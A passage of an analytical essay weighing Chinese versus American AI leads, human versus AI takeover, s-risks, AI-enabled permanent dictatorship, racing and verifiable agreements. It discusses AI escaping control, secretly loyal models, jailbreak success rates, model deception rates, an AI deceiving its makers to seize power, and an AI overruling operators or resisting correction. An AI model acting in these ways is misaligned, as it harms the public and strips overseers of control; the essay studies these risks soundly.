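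A second forum writer was more ambivalent after listening to Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics. The argument is that a party obsessed with staying in power would see a superintelligence it couldn't control as a rival, so the more power-hungry the party is, the more it can be trusted to stop a rogue AI.

There is some evidence that China is more willing than the United States to put other priorities ahead of AI. China refused Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington lifted a ban on selling them, apparently to protect its own chip industry. The government has also publicised court rulings that protect workers whose jobs AI could do. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. This suggests that Beijing cares about jobs and self-sufficiency, but it doesn't show that Beijing would stop a project it thought was about to reach superintelligence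 first.

The party also seems to be planning to place officials in companies to watch for AI that resists control. The writer, citing the Chernobyl disaster, worries that these officials would ignore warnings because reporting a problem could ruin their careers. An engineer who warned the public might be punished, so the warning would have to reach someone senior who wanted to hear it. An American engineer can go to the press, but the government might not act until the AI had escaped.

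*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), by the University of Hong Kong legal scholar Veitch, doubts that authoritarian governments have any advantage in controlling AI. Veitch argues that states rule through laws backed by punishment, but an autonomous AI doesn't fear punishment or fit legal ideas such as intention and responsibility. As governments build AI into surveillance, defence and administration, they come to depend on something they can't hold to account. This is a good reason to doubt that harsh laws would be enough, but governments can also use force. A democratic or authoritarian government could cut the power to a data centre if it noticed the danger in time and could manage without the AI.

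Chinese companies have worse safety records in some respects. Anthropic says only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But a model that is easy to misuse is not necessarily more likely to seize power.

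Some people also fear that training models to repeat the party's version of history teaches them to deceive. The second forum writer found no evidence of this. In one comparison, the Chinese model GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, 14.5%, while two open models from OpenAI had rates of 47% and 59%. Those were the only American models tested, so the comparison can't show which country's AI is more honest.

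Some Chinese researchers and the Chinese government have also expressed concern about losing control of AI. In 2023, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed an international statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. That October, the Chinese government said in its Global AI Governance Initiative that AI should always remain under human control. Anthropic agrees that more researchers in China now worry about safety, but says their laboratories' practices still fall short of American standards.

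How much more cautious a Chinese project would have to be to make a Chinese lead preferable depends on how the two futures compare if nobody loses control. Suppose, for illustration, that an American-led future is worth 30 points, a Chinese-led one 10 and an AI takeover 0. If the American project has a 30% chance of keeping control, its expected value is 9 points, so the Chinese project would need a 90% chance to match it. Someone who cares only about people alive now might score the two futures at 90 and 80, in which case the Chinese project would need only about a 34% chance. The party's caution therefore matters much more to someone who thinks ordinary life would be similar under either country.

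### Amodei's order of threats

Amodei's January essay ranks the actors who might use AI to seize or extend power. It considers who has the most access to AI, who already has the most political power and who has a history of repression. In order of severity, Amodei worries about:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, because China is second only to the United States in AI, is the country most likely to overtake it, and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.
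2. Democracies with competitive AI, because their governments could turn these tools on their own citizens, and so few people are needed to operate them that the usual safeguards might fail.
3. Other undemocratic countries with large data centres, because they could seize the centres and run advanced AI on them, though most can't develop it themselves.
4. AI companies, because they have the models, the expertise and influence over millions of users, but lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

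The Chinese Communist Party's political power and repression are strong reasons to rank it first. Its access to AI is a weaker reason, since China is behind and Amodei expects it to still lack advanced chips during the critical period, which he places within the next several years. The United States has the best AI, so it ranks below China only because Amodei trusts its safeguards more, though he admits that some democracies' safeguards are eroding. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi writes that the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others.

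The last two places in Amodei's ranking are the hardest to defend. A country that seizes a data centre can run somebody else's AI, while a company can train its own and perhaps make it secretly loyal. Amodei answers that much of what a company would need to do is illegal or would look very suspicious. That is a real obstacle as long as courts and regulators can find out what the company is doing. thezvi calls it curious that companies come only fourth, and Amodei acknowledges that ranking AI companies is awkward for the head of one. His company, Anthropic, also competes with Chinese laboratories and supplies AI to the American government, so it has an interest in who is ranked at the top of the list as well as at the bottom.

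The ranking combines how likely each actor is to seize power with how badly it might use that power, so it doesn't show whether a Chinese-led future would be worse than rule by a company's chief executive. It also leaves out misaligned AI, which the essay treats separately. Some of the harm Amodei fears could happen without any actor winning, because several countries with powerful AI could be unable to conquer one another but still use it to make their own governments impossible to overthrow.

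### What would differ from an American lead

The two countries have very different institutions today, but a difference matters in the long run only if it remains after governments no longer need people's work or obedience.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People with influence | Mainly a few party leaders | Voters, legislators, judges and rival parties |
| Succession | Party leaders choose; no presidential term limit since 2018 | Regular elections; nobody can win the presidency more than twice |
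| Room for dissent | The party censors critics and suppresses organised opposition | The constitution protects speech, the press and opposition |
| Foreigners | No vote | No vote, though voters and the press can object on their behalf |

The number of people with influence could shrink in both China and the United States. A Chinese leader could use AI to replace ordinary soldiers and officials, and a loyal AI army would also remove the need for the senior party figures who control parts of the army and the state. Rule by the party could then become rule by one person without a coup. In the United States, somebody would first have to defeat or hollow out institutions with a legal right to object. thezvi expects the foundations of democracy to stop working by default once the state no longer needs its people, so this difference between the countries may last only if those institutions control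 the AI by then.

Several people who replied to the second forum writer had similar doubts. One thought it naive to expect democracy to control an American superintelligence, because whoever was in office at the time would control it. Another thought a superintelligence that obeyed the party might be no worse than one under the current American administration, but expected the next administration to be better. This argument for elections works only if another election takes place while the result can still change who commands the AI.

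Authoritarian governments can change course too, often when a leader dies. China abandoned many of Mao Zedong's economic policies within a few years of his death in 1976. But if AI greatly extended lives, a ruler might never have a successor, while even a healthy president would still face elections on a fixed schedule. Succession may therefore be the most important difference between an authoritarian state and a democracy, though a president who controlled an AI army could ignore elections.

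Dissent may be the most fragile. Taiwan was under martial law until 1987 and first elected its president directly in 1996, after opponents had organised and protested for years. Amodei warns that powerful AI could read and understand all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. Opponents could then be stopped before they began to organise. One reader told the second forum writer that the party might also use AI to enforce loyalty better than people can, and the writer accepted that the post had neglected this. The American government could buy the same technology. Amodei thinks the Constitution might even allow the government to record every conversation in public places, and he wants new laws, or perhaps a constitutional amendment, to protect people better against such abuses.

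Foreigners would lack a vote in either case, and a Gallup poll cited by the second forum writer found that more people worldwide disapprove than approve of each country's leadership. In its 2023 initiative, China says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or political system, and opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. Many governments may find that more attractive than an American plan to stay ahead of everyone. But a country that is behind has good reason to ask for equality, so the initiative is weak evidence of what China would do with a decisive lead. American promises to leave other countries alone are also weak evidence of what the United States would do with one.

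The choice also depends on where someone lives. The second forum writer, a citizen of an American ally, would still slightly prefer the United States to win, but can see why much of the world might not. Someone in Taiwan, which the party claims as Chinese territory, has far more to lose from a Chinese lead than someone in a country that neither power threatens.

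## The worst cases and how long they would last

An unlikely future can matter more than the most likely one if it is bad enough, but people comparing a dictator with a misaligned AI, or a Chinese lead with an American one, usually picture the most likely future under each. People who study s-risks worry about futures far worse than extinction, in which huge numbers of people, animals or digital minds suffer intensely, perhaps for as long as the universe can support them.

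### How a small chance can decide the ranking

Suppose a human takeover usually leads to a future worth 10 points and an AI takeover usually leads to one worth 2, but each has a small chance of leading to a terrible future. A score of −1,000 means that someone would risk the terrible future, rather than accept extinction, only if the best feasible future were at least ten times as likely as the terrible one. All the numbers in the table are invented.

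| Score of the terrible future | Its chance after a human takeover | Its chance after an AI takeover | Value of human takeover | Value of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none possible) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| −100 | 1% | 0.1% | 8.9 | 1.9 |
| −1,000 | 1% | 0.1% | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| −1,000 | 1% | 1% | −0.1 | −8.0 |

In the third row, human takeover is worse than AI takeover, even though it would turn out better 99% of the time. If AI takeover has a 0.1% chance of disaster, human takeover becomes worse once its own chance passes about 0.9%. If nothing could score below −100, that threshold would rise to about 7%. A high chance of disaster doesn't change the order if both takeovers share it, as in the last row. The ranking therefore depends on how much more likely one kind of ruler is to cause extreme suffering, and on how far below zero the scale goes.

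### Cruelty as a goal

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point out that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits took part in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. They fear that a similar person with far more advanced technology could cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

People can also be cruel out of conviction. Althaus and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, describe fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. They count 116 episodes of deliberate mass killing since 1800 with more than 100,000 deaths each. The ten worst account for 68% of the deaths, and they classify fanaticism as a major cause of eight of those ten, though they acknowledge that many of their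 classifications are debatable. They leave out accidental famines and epidemics because they want to know what people did on purpose. They expect accidents to matter less, and the wishes of the powerful to matter more, as technology improves.

Keeping narcissists and psychopaths out of power would not be enough, because a fanatic can be unselfish, even willing to die for the cause. Wise advice might not help much either, because someone who believes they already have the whole truth sees no reason to learn more, and the person they wish they were may be even more devout.

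An indifferent AI lacks these motives, and Davidson expects developers to avoid rewarding sadism or revenge in training. An AI that wants to fill the galaxy with factories gains nothing from anyone's pain. Some human rulers are less frightening for the same reason. In a comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, someone defending the report argued that a pure conqueror has no reason to want anyone to suffer forever, and might still reflect, compromise and trade.

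But an AI might not be indifferent. It could take on the values of fanatical or malevolent developers, or try too hard to please a fanatical owner. Althaus and colleagues imagine an AI that builds a real heaven and hell to make its owner's scriptures come true, without anyone asking it to. They call this conceivable, and a much stronger claim would be hard to support.

### Who would create a hell

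For the worst futures to last, somebody has to want the suffering to continue, and some people say they do. Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and kept 1,084 after dropping those who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, or seriously contradicted themselves, for example by saying that 80% of people deserve extremely happy lives and 60% deserve unbearable pain forever.

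Participants rated three statements about endless punishment. To count as endorsing one, they had to agree with it, choose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and say that at least 1% of humanity deserves this.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell doesn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people forever | 11–14% | 19–25% |
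| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

About 16–19% of Chinese participants and roughly 10–14% of Americans consistently endorsed such statements, according to one of the researchers, who was replying to the forum writer who had compared Chinese and American leads.

Another forum user doubted the data because, in one set of results, a quarter of the Chinese participants seemed to think that at least 58% of all people deserve eternal pain. The user suspected that many had answered at random. The researcher explained that those results included people who had failed the checks. After those people were removed, a quarter of the Chinese participants said that at least 10% of people deserve eternal pain. The user replied that if so many Chinese participants had been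 careless, the filtered answers were probably less reliable too.

Clare Harris, who analysed the survey, answered that people clicking at random would rarely meet all the conditions. "Forever" was the last of eleven options, so a random clicker would qualify on the hell question about 4% of the time, well below the reported rates. Removing the attention checks also made little difference to the main results. This is a good answer to the worry about random clicking, but it doesn't rule out people who skim the questions, see the words "evil people" and pick the harshest answer every time.

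The comparison between countries is less reliable than the overall finding. Only 13% of the Pakistani participants passed the filters. The researchers also recruited British and American participants through the website Prolific, but used Positly for the other four countries. Americans recruited through Prolific were nearly three times as likely to be atheists or agnostics as a separate group of Americans from Positly. Some of the gap between China and the United States could therefore come from differences between the two websites' users.

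Even the American figures could affect the ranking. If 12% of potential rulers hold this view and one in ten of those would act on it, the chance of a ruler creating a hell would be 1.2%, enough to make human takeover worse than AI takeover in the third row of the first table. But agreeing with a statement is easy, and the true share who would act might be one in ten thousand. Althaus and colleagues worry that AI could make acting almost as easy, since a ruler would only have to state a wish. They also note that most Christians and Muslims would regard a hell built by humans as blasphemy, because both religions leave judgement to God.

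The survey is weak evidence about whether a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one, because a few leaders would decide rather than a random sample of citizens. Althaus and colleagues also regard today's Communist Party as pragmatic and free of religious fanaticism. Still, about a sixth of the participants from a mostly atheist or agnostic country endorsed eternal punishment, so the attitude doesn't depend on religion.

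### Threats, war and labour

A ruler who doesn't enjoy cruelty might still threaten it to get something. Nobody suffers if the victim gives in, but if the victim refuses, the ruler may carry out the threat so that people will believe the next one. An AI that doesn't care about pain could do the same to someone who does.

Davidson considers it "a very big deal" that humans are less competent than the AIs that could seize power. An AI would have to be extremely smart to seize power, so it should avoid huge mistakes, including mishandling threats. But Davidson grants that a human who followed an AI's advice could do equally well.

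A ruler might not follow an AI's advice about war, and the rulers who most need it may be the least willing to take it. Althaus and colleagues cite Japan and ISIS as examples of fanatics overestimating their chances. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and brought a largely isolationist United States into the war. ISIS, with a budget of perhaps $2 billion, fought a coalition backed by the United States, whose military spending was in the hundreds of billions. The AI's competence isn't purely reassuring either, because an AI that is good at avoiding pointless conflicts would also be good at extortion.

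Fanatics also face the problem that other people find their threats easier to believe than their promises. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to demand more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. An AI that had just taken power by deceiving its makers might have the same problem, because people would know it could hurt them but would have no reason to trust its offers.

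Some of the worst cases can occur even when control of the world is shared, because fanatics could do enormous harm with only a small part of it. If a universe full of suffering is worth −1,000 points, filling 1% of the universe with suffering would subtract 10 points, enough to cancel out a future otherwise worth 10. Althaus and colleagues think it fairly plausible that a small fanatical power could survive indefinitely among larger ones.

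Suffering could also be a by-product of work. Whoever runs the economy might create vast numbers of digital minds as workers and choose the most productive designs, whether or not they suffer. Nobody knows whether a mind that suffers would work better than one that doesn't. An indifferent AI would have no reason to make its workers suffer, but also no reason to check whether they do. Humans have a poor record of preventing suffering in production, since factory farming kills hundreds of billions of animals a year, but at least some people object to it. This kind of suffering could occur under an AI or human rulers, so the main reason to expect worse extremes from human rulers is deliberate cruelty.

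### How past dictatorships ended

A terrible regime is a tragedy for the people who live under it even if it lasts only thirteen years, but one that lasted a billion years could outweigh everything else in the future. Hitler's regime fell to foreign armies. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. In "The totalitarian threat", a 2008 book chapter that he previewed on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was just lucky.

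Caplan argues that a regime lasts only if each new leader believes in it as firmly as the last one did. While freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the regime. He concludes that the greatest technological danger is anything that solves this problem of succession, and the greatest political danger is movement towards world government. One Econlib reader disagreed about world government, arguing that a carefully designed world federation would have no foreign enemies, so a would-be despot would lack the usual excuse for emergency powers.

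Althaus and colleagues find that internal protest never brought down the most fanatical and totalitarian regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Peaceful protest has brought down many other governments, including those of the Philippines in 1986 and Tunisia in 2011. The communist governments of Eastern Europe also fell to protesters in 1989, but only after Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to liberalise the Soviet Union.

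### How AI could make a regime permanent

Lock-in means that a state of affairs becomes practically impossible to reverse for a very long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could make this possible for whole societies. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill builds on their argument and adds several other ways lock-in could happen.

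| What has ended or changed regimes | How AI could prevent it | What might still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies | Much longer lives, or an emulation of the ruler on a computer | Copies of the ruler could become rivals |
| Successors want something else | AIs trained to keep the ruler's values | The training could fail |
| People revolt | Robot soldiers and police, or subjects designed to approve | Somebody could tamper with the robots |
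| Foreign powers interfere | World domination, or borders that nobody can attack | The regime has to achieve this first |
| Events take leaders by surprise | Better forecasts, and eventually no new inventions | Change may be fastest just after the takeover |

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's central case is a world power that wants to keep one constitution forever. It trains an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, and makes every military and police robot obey that AI. It then stores copies of this AI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all. AIs that keep learning might slowly change their goals, so the regime occasionally loads a stored copy and has it check the current ones. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever Americans disagreed about what their Constitution meant.

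The method would work as well for good laws as for bad ones. Two countries could use it to enforce a peace treaty that neither would otherwise trust the other to keep.

MacAskill also imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AI that closely imitated him. Copies of him could then fill the Politburo, the army and the police. This would remove the succession problem only if the copies were loyal to one another. Stalin spent much of his life getting rid of rivals, and copies who each wanted to rule might do the same to one another. The regime would be safer with AIs that shared Stalin's aims for the country but did not want to rule it.

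MacAskill thinks a permanent dictator would be much more likely to design new people and digital minds that approve of the regime than to rule a population that secretly hates it, which is what people usually picture. The ruler would not need to spy on them, because none would ever rebel. Such a society might be less fearful than Stalin's and less likely to change.

Some of these technologies could also make the ruler's own views permanent. A zealot might have their brain altered so that no evidence could ever shake their faith, which would remove even the hope that they might reconsider after a thousand years.

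### Whether lock-in is plausible

According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a totalitarian regime would have to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home, and political and social change to become stable. The article calls this a tall order.

MacAskill replies that the regime wouldn't need to do it all at once. Leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to become secure for another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk to the regime keeps shrinking from one period to the next. Suppose the regime has a 10% chance of falling in its first ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before, with half the risk. The chance that it never falls is about 81%. If the risk stayed at 10% in every period, the regime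 would have only a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and would almost certainly fall in the end.

Every society so far has changed, which gives some reason to doubt that the risk would keep halving. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but then settles in one slot. Past rulers failed to control the future because they died, couldn't choose the values of the next generation and kept facing new inventions. If all those causes of change disappear, the past is a poor guide to how long a society would stay the same.

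One reader of the forum post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* thought that society would become less stable if people could modify themselves and design new beings. This seems right if many people can do so in different ways, since new kinds of minds would have new aims. It is less convincing if one ruler decides which kinds can exist. Lock-in is therefore more plausible after a takeover than under shared control.

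The evidence for all this is an argument about what future technology will allow. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, written by someone who takes lock-in seriously, calls the blog's earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". That discussion relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote the much fuller treatment in *AGI and Lock-in*. Even *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that someone can give an AI exactly the goals they want and keep those goals from drifting for millions of years. If a dictator tried this and got the goals slightly wrong, the dictatorship might end in an AI takeover instead of freedom.

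### Which outcomes people could undo

The outcomes differ in who could still change them and in what would remove that chance.

| Outcome | What could still change it | What would remove that chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | The AIs revise their goals, or human survivors regain influence | The AIs preserve their goals exactly, or no humans survive |
| Human takeover | The ruler dies, gives up power or faces a revolt | An immortal ruler with loyal robots and designed subjects |
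| An authoritarian state's victory | A new leader, or a split within the ruling party | AIs that replace both successors and party factions |
| A democratic country's lead | Elections, courts and public opinion | A coup, or an AI-enforced constitution that shuts foreigners out for good |
| Shared control | Bargaining, competition and people moving elsewhere | Permanent claims in space that nobody can challenge |

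As the last row shows, spreading power doesn't guarantee that people can correct mistakes. If star systems turn out to be easy to defend, whoever settles them first could keep them forever. That would protect free societies from conquest, but also a cruel regime from anyone who wanted to rescue its victims, much as North Korea's ability to inflict enormous damage deters intervention today.

After an AI takeover, the AIs' own civilisation would probably leave no room for another species or aliens to replace humanity, whereas other ways for humanity to die out could leave that possibility open. MacAskill estimates that if a pandemic killed every human but spared most other mammals, there would be a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Treating both as exactly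 50%, the chance that this region would stay empty is 25%. For the long-run future, whether AI takeover is worse than a deadly pandemic depends on whether the AIs' civilisation would be worse than whatever might otherwise have replaced humanity.

MacAskill accepts that a dictator might later give up power or reflect at length on what is worth doing, but he doesn't expect it, given the kind of person likely to seize power. Still, a ruler who cares about some ordinary human things seems more likely to change their mind than an AI that has made exact copies of its goals and checks the copies for errors.

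Unlike extinction, a tyranny leaves survivors who might win back their freedom. Whether that makes it better than extinction depends on how likely they are to succeed and how bad the tyranny would be if it never ended. Suppose extinction is worth 0 points and recovery would lead to a future worth 10, soon enough that the earlier suffering would count for little in the long-run total. A tyranny worth −5 points if it never ended would then be better than extinction if it had more than a one in three chance of ending. At −20 points the chance would have to exceed two in three, and at −1,000 it would have to exceed 99%.

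A tyranny is probably easiest to overthrow early, while the ruler still needs human engineers, soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Even if humanity survives, there may be nobody left who wants to be free if the whole remaining population has been designed to love its ruler.

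## How reducing one risk changes the others

A permanent dictatorship would need AI that does exactly what its owner wants, and much alignment research tries to build AI like that. This research can therefore make AI takeover less likely but dictatorship more likely. Proposals to merge AI projects, get further ahead of China or slow AI down can also reduce one risk while increasing another.

### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

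Kastner hopes that fear of causing an AI takeover will deter some people from attempting a coup. Making AI more reliable removes that fear, so alignment research could encourage human takeovers while it prevents AI takeovers.

Some invented numbers illustrate when this would matter. If the first superintelligence has a 70% chance of obeying its operators, and takes over whenever it doesn't, the risk of AI takeover is 30%. If somebody uses it to seize power in 10% of the cases where it obeys, the risk of human takeover is 7%. If research then raises the chance of obedience to 90%, the risk of AI takeover falls to 10%, but the risk of human takeover rises to 9% because there are more cases in which a coup could work. If the more obedient AI also leads twice as many people to try, the risk of human takeover rises to 18%.

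Even then, the research lowers the risk of an AI takeover by 20 percentage points and raises the risk of a human takeover by 11. It does more harm than good only if a human takeover would lose more than 1.8 times as much value as an AI takeover. If the better AI doesn't lead more people to attempt a takeover, a human takeover would have to be more than ten times as bad for the research to do more harm than good.

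Distrust of AI is also a poor safeguard, because it deters only cautious plotters. A reckless plotter might use an unreliable AI anyway and cause the AI takeover that the others feared. If an AI hid its goals well, it would seem reliable, and even cautious plotters would not be deterred.

Developers could build AI that refuses to help with a coup. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, compare this to soldiers refusing illegal orders, and say the AI would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Somebody would have to choose those principles, and an AI that overrules its operators might also overrule them when they try to correct a fault in it. This danger is smaller if the AI can decline to help but never resists being shut down.

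### One project or several

Companies in the same country race one another as well as foreign rivals. A government that merged them into a single project could slow down without worrying that a domestic competitor would overtake it.

Concentrating power could also keep dangerous technology from spreading. If superintelligence could cheaply design weapons that nobody can defend against, every extra group with unrestricted access could cause a disaster. An attacker would need only one weapon that defenders had not prepared for. Once a model's files are public, nobody can recall them. On this view, somebody has to restrict access early and have enough power to enforce the restrictions, so some concentration of power is unavoidable.

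Merging AI projects into one would create a more valuable target than any single company, and there would be no rival AI to expose a plot to seize it. Forethought advises against a merger unless other risks make it necessary. Katzke and Futerman add that a highly centralised project is easier to destroy in a single military attack, and that extreme security might put off the best researchers.

Limiting the spread doesn't require a single project. A few companies under close inspection could keep their models away from terrorists and still check one another, though they would keep racing unless the government limited how fast each could develop AI. If there has to be only one project, requiring Congress to approve its main aims would be one way to share control among more people. How much centralisation is worth accepting depends largely on how cheap the worst weapons turn out to be and how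 hard they are to stop, which nobody knows yet.

### Why a race could defeat itself

A merger ends the race only within one country, and other countries might take it as the start of an international one. Katzke and Futerman argue against people like Aschenbrenner who want the United States to win such a race. For the sake of argument, they accept two of their opponents' assumptions: that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They conclude that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

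If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, China has a reason to stop the American project before it is finished. China could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones, hoping to keep the war limited. In one war game about a race to very advanced AI, countries that had fallen behind regularly went to war.

The United States could avoid a Chinese attack if China didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but Katzke and Futerman reply that there would then be no rival to race against. The United States could try to work in secret, but data centres, energy use and supply chains are hard to hide. China might also hold off if it expected to win, but it would expect that only if the race were so close that neither side could spare time for safety. China can keep up if it steals American research, but preventing the theft gives it more reason to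 attack.

The reply about an unaware rival doesn't account for the possibility that a country uninterested in superintelligence today may be interested in five years. Someone who expects that might want to build it first. China doesn't seem to be racing to superintelligence yet, so this is probably the best answer for those who favor racing.

An AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman argue that people are more likely to lose control of such an AI if the racers' assumptions are true, though they take no position on how likely loss of control is overall. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up, so the decisive advantage the racers expect probably requires a sudden jump in ability. Methods that controlled the AI before the jump might fail after it, and developers would have little time to invent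 new ones. A race also draws resources away from work on control methods.

Even if the United States avoided war and kept control of its AI, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by a democratic United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia. But they doubt the United States would stay democratic, because a project built quickly and in secret would give the public no say.

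A large lead might reduce the last two dangers by leaving time for safety work, as Aschenbrenner argued, and for Congress and the public to debate how to use the AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Amodei says US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than that lead, so Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls for a deal with China. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the group wants the United States to develop AI as slowly as it could without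 losing. A longer lead would let the United States go more slowly, but if Katzke and Futerman are right about war, it would also give China more reason to attack.

### Agreements that both sides can check

Katzke and Futerman think an AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does, and races only for fear of being left behind. Many people instead assume it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with these payoffs.

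| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 10 for each | 0 for the US, 2 for China |
| **The US races** | 2 for the US, 0 for China | 1 for each |

If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still make holding back the better choice.

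This result depends on giving a lone winner only 2 points, because of the dangers of war, loss of control and dictatorship. If winning alone were worth 9 points, *p* would have to be above 50%. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust would help. Someone who expects alignment to be easy and American democracy to survive could reasonably choose a number that high. The payoffs also depend on what the decision-maker believes, so a president who thinks the dangers are exaggerated would race even if the experts were right about them.

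Katzke and Futerman also show why good intentions aren't enough without an agreement. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control and threaten human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and considers that outcome just as bad. A government that cares only about national survival would build the superintelligence. By the same reasoning, an agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10% would change its decision.

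Arms control treaties are rare partly because inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating may also see military secrets. Treaties work best for weapons that are easy to tell apart from civilian technology and that the rest of the economy doesn't depend on. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to meet both, because it would need huge data centres that satellites can see, and the economy would not depend on it before it was finished.

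That is less convincing now. The companies closest to superintelligence also sell AI to the public, and the AI they already have helps to build the next generation. Inspectors would have to find out what a data centre was doing, not just that it existed. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would also get harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

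*AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed proposal from the AI Futures Project, has the United States and China pause frontier research for a couple of years and take elaborate precautions against cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the proposal's picture of world leaders setting aside politics and greed as a bit like a fairy tale.

The reaction to Amodei's September essay supports that doubt. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed his proposal to slow down, but Trump rejected it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The two governments have made a more modest start with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes the White House's steps to set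 it up.

### What safety costs the leader

Opponents of AI regulation often say it would let China win the AI race. In the November 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates how far regulation would set the United States back. The main safety bills of the time required the biggest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He guesses the tests would cost a company about $25 million, while training a single model might soon cost $25 billion or more. People at AI companies told him that delays and added complexity would bring the total to about 1% of training costs. He allows another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits.

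The United States had about ten times as much computing power as China. If the rules added 2% to its costs, it could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of 10 times. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If the lead is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio, the rules would shorten the lead by three to six days.

Chip sales matter far more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if Washington also allowed sales of advanced chips to China. On the same logarithmic scale, the United States would lose 8 to 17 months if its advantage fell from 10 times to twice.

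Export controls also have drawbacks. They encourage China to make its own chips, though Alexander expects it to do that anyway. Smuggling and loopholes also weaken them, as Feith (2026) warned a Senate committee in June, while arguing that the United States must win the race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes the controls partly to a belief that whoever reaches human-level AI first wins everything, and criticises that view. If the controls persuade Beijing that Washington wants permanent dominance, they make an agreement harder to reach. But they also give China something to gain from an agreement, and Amodei wants to keep them while the two countries talk.

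Some safety measures could even help the leader. Alexander points out that a data centre secure enough to keep an AI from escaping also keeps out spies. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle and would help inspectors verify a future pause.

However, his estimate covers only disclosure and testing, and the proposals of late 2026 go much further. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six or seven months behind American ones, and says they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from them. Limits on computing power would therefore reduce the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. ChinaTalk cites one estimate that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power produces a lead of about 13 months. If each halving of that advantage shortens the lead by the same amount, American companies could give up half their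 computing power and lose only about three months.

Holding finished models back from the public might protect the lead over China, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer to copy them. But it would also give a company's executives exclusive access to the best AI for longer, which would raise the risk of a coup at home.

### The pauses of 2026

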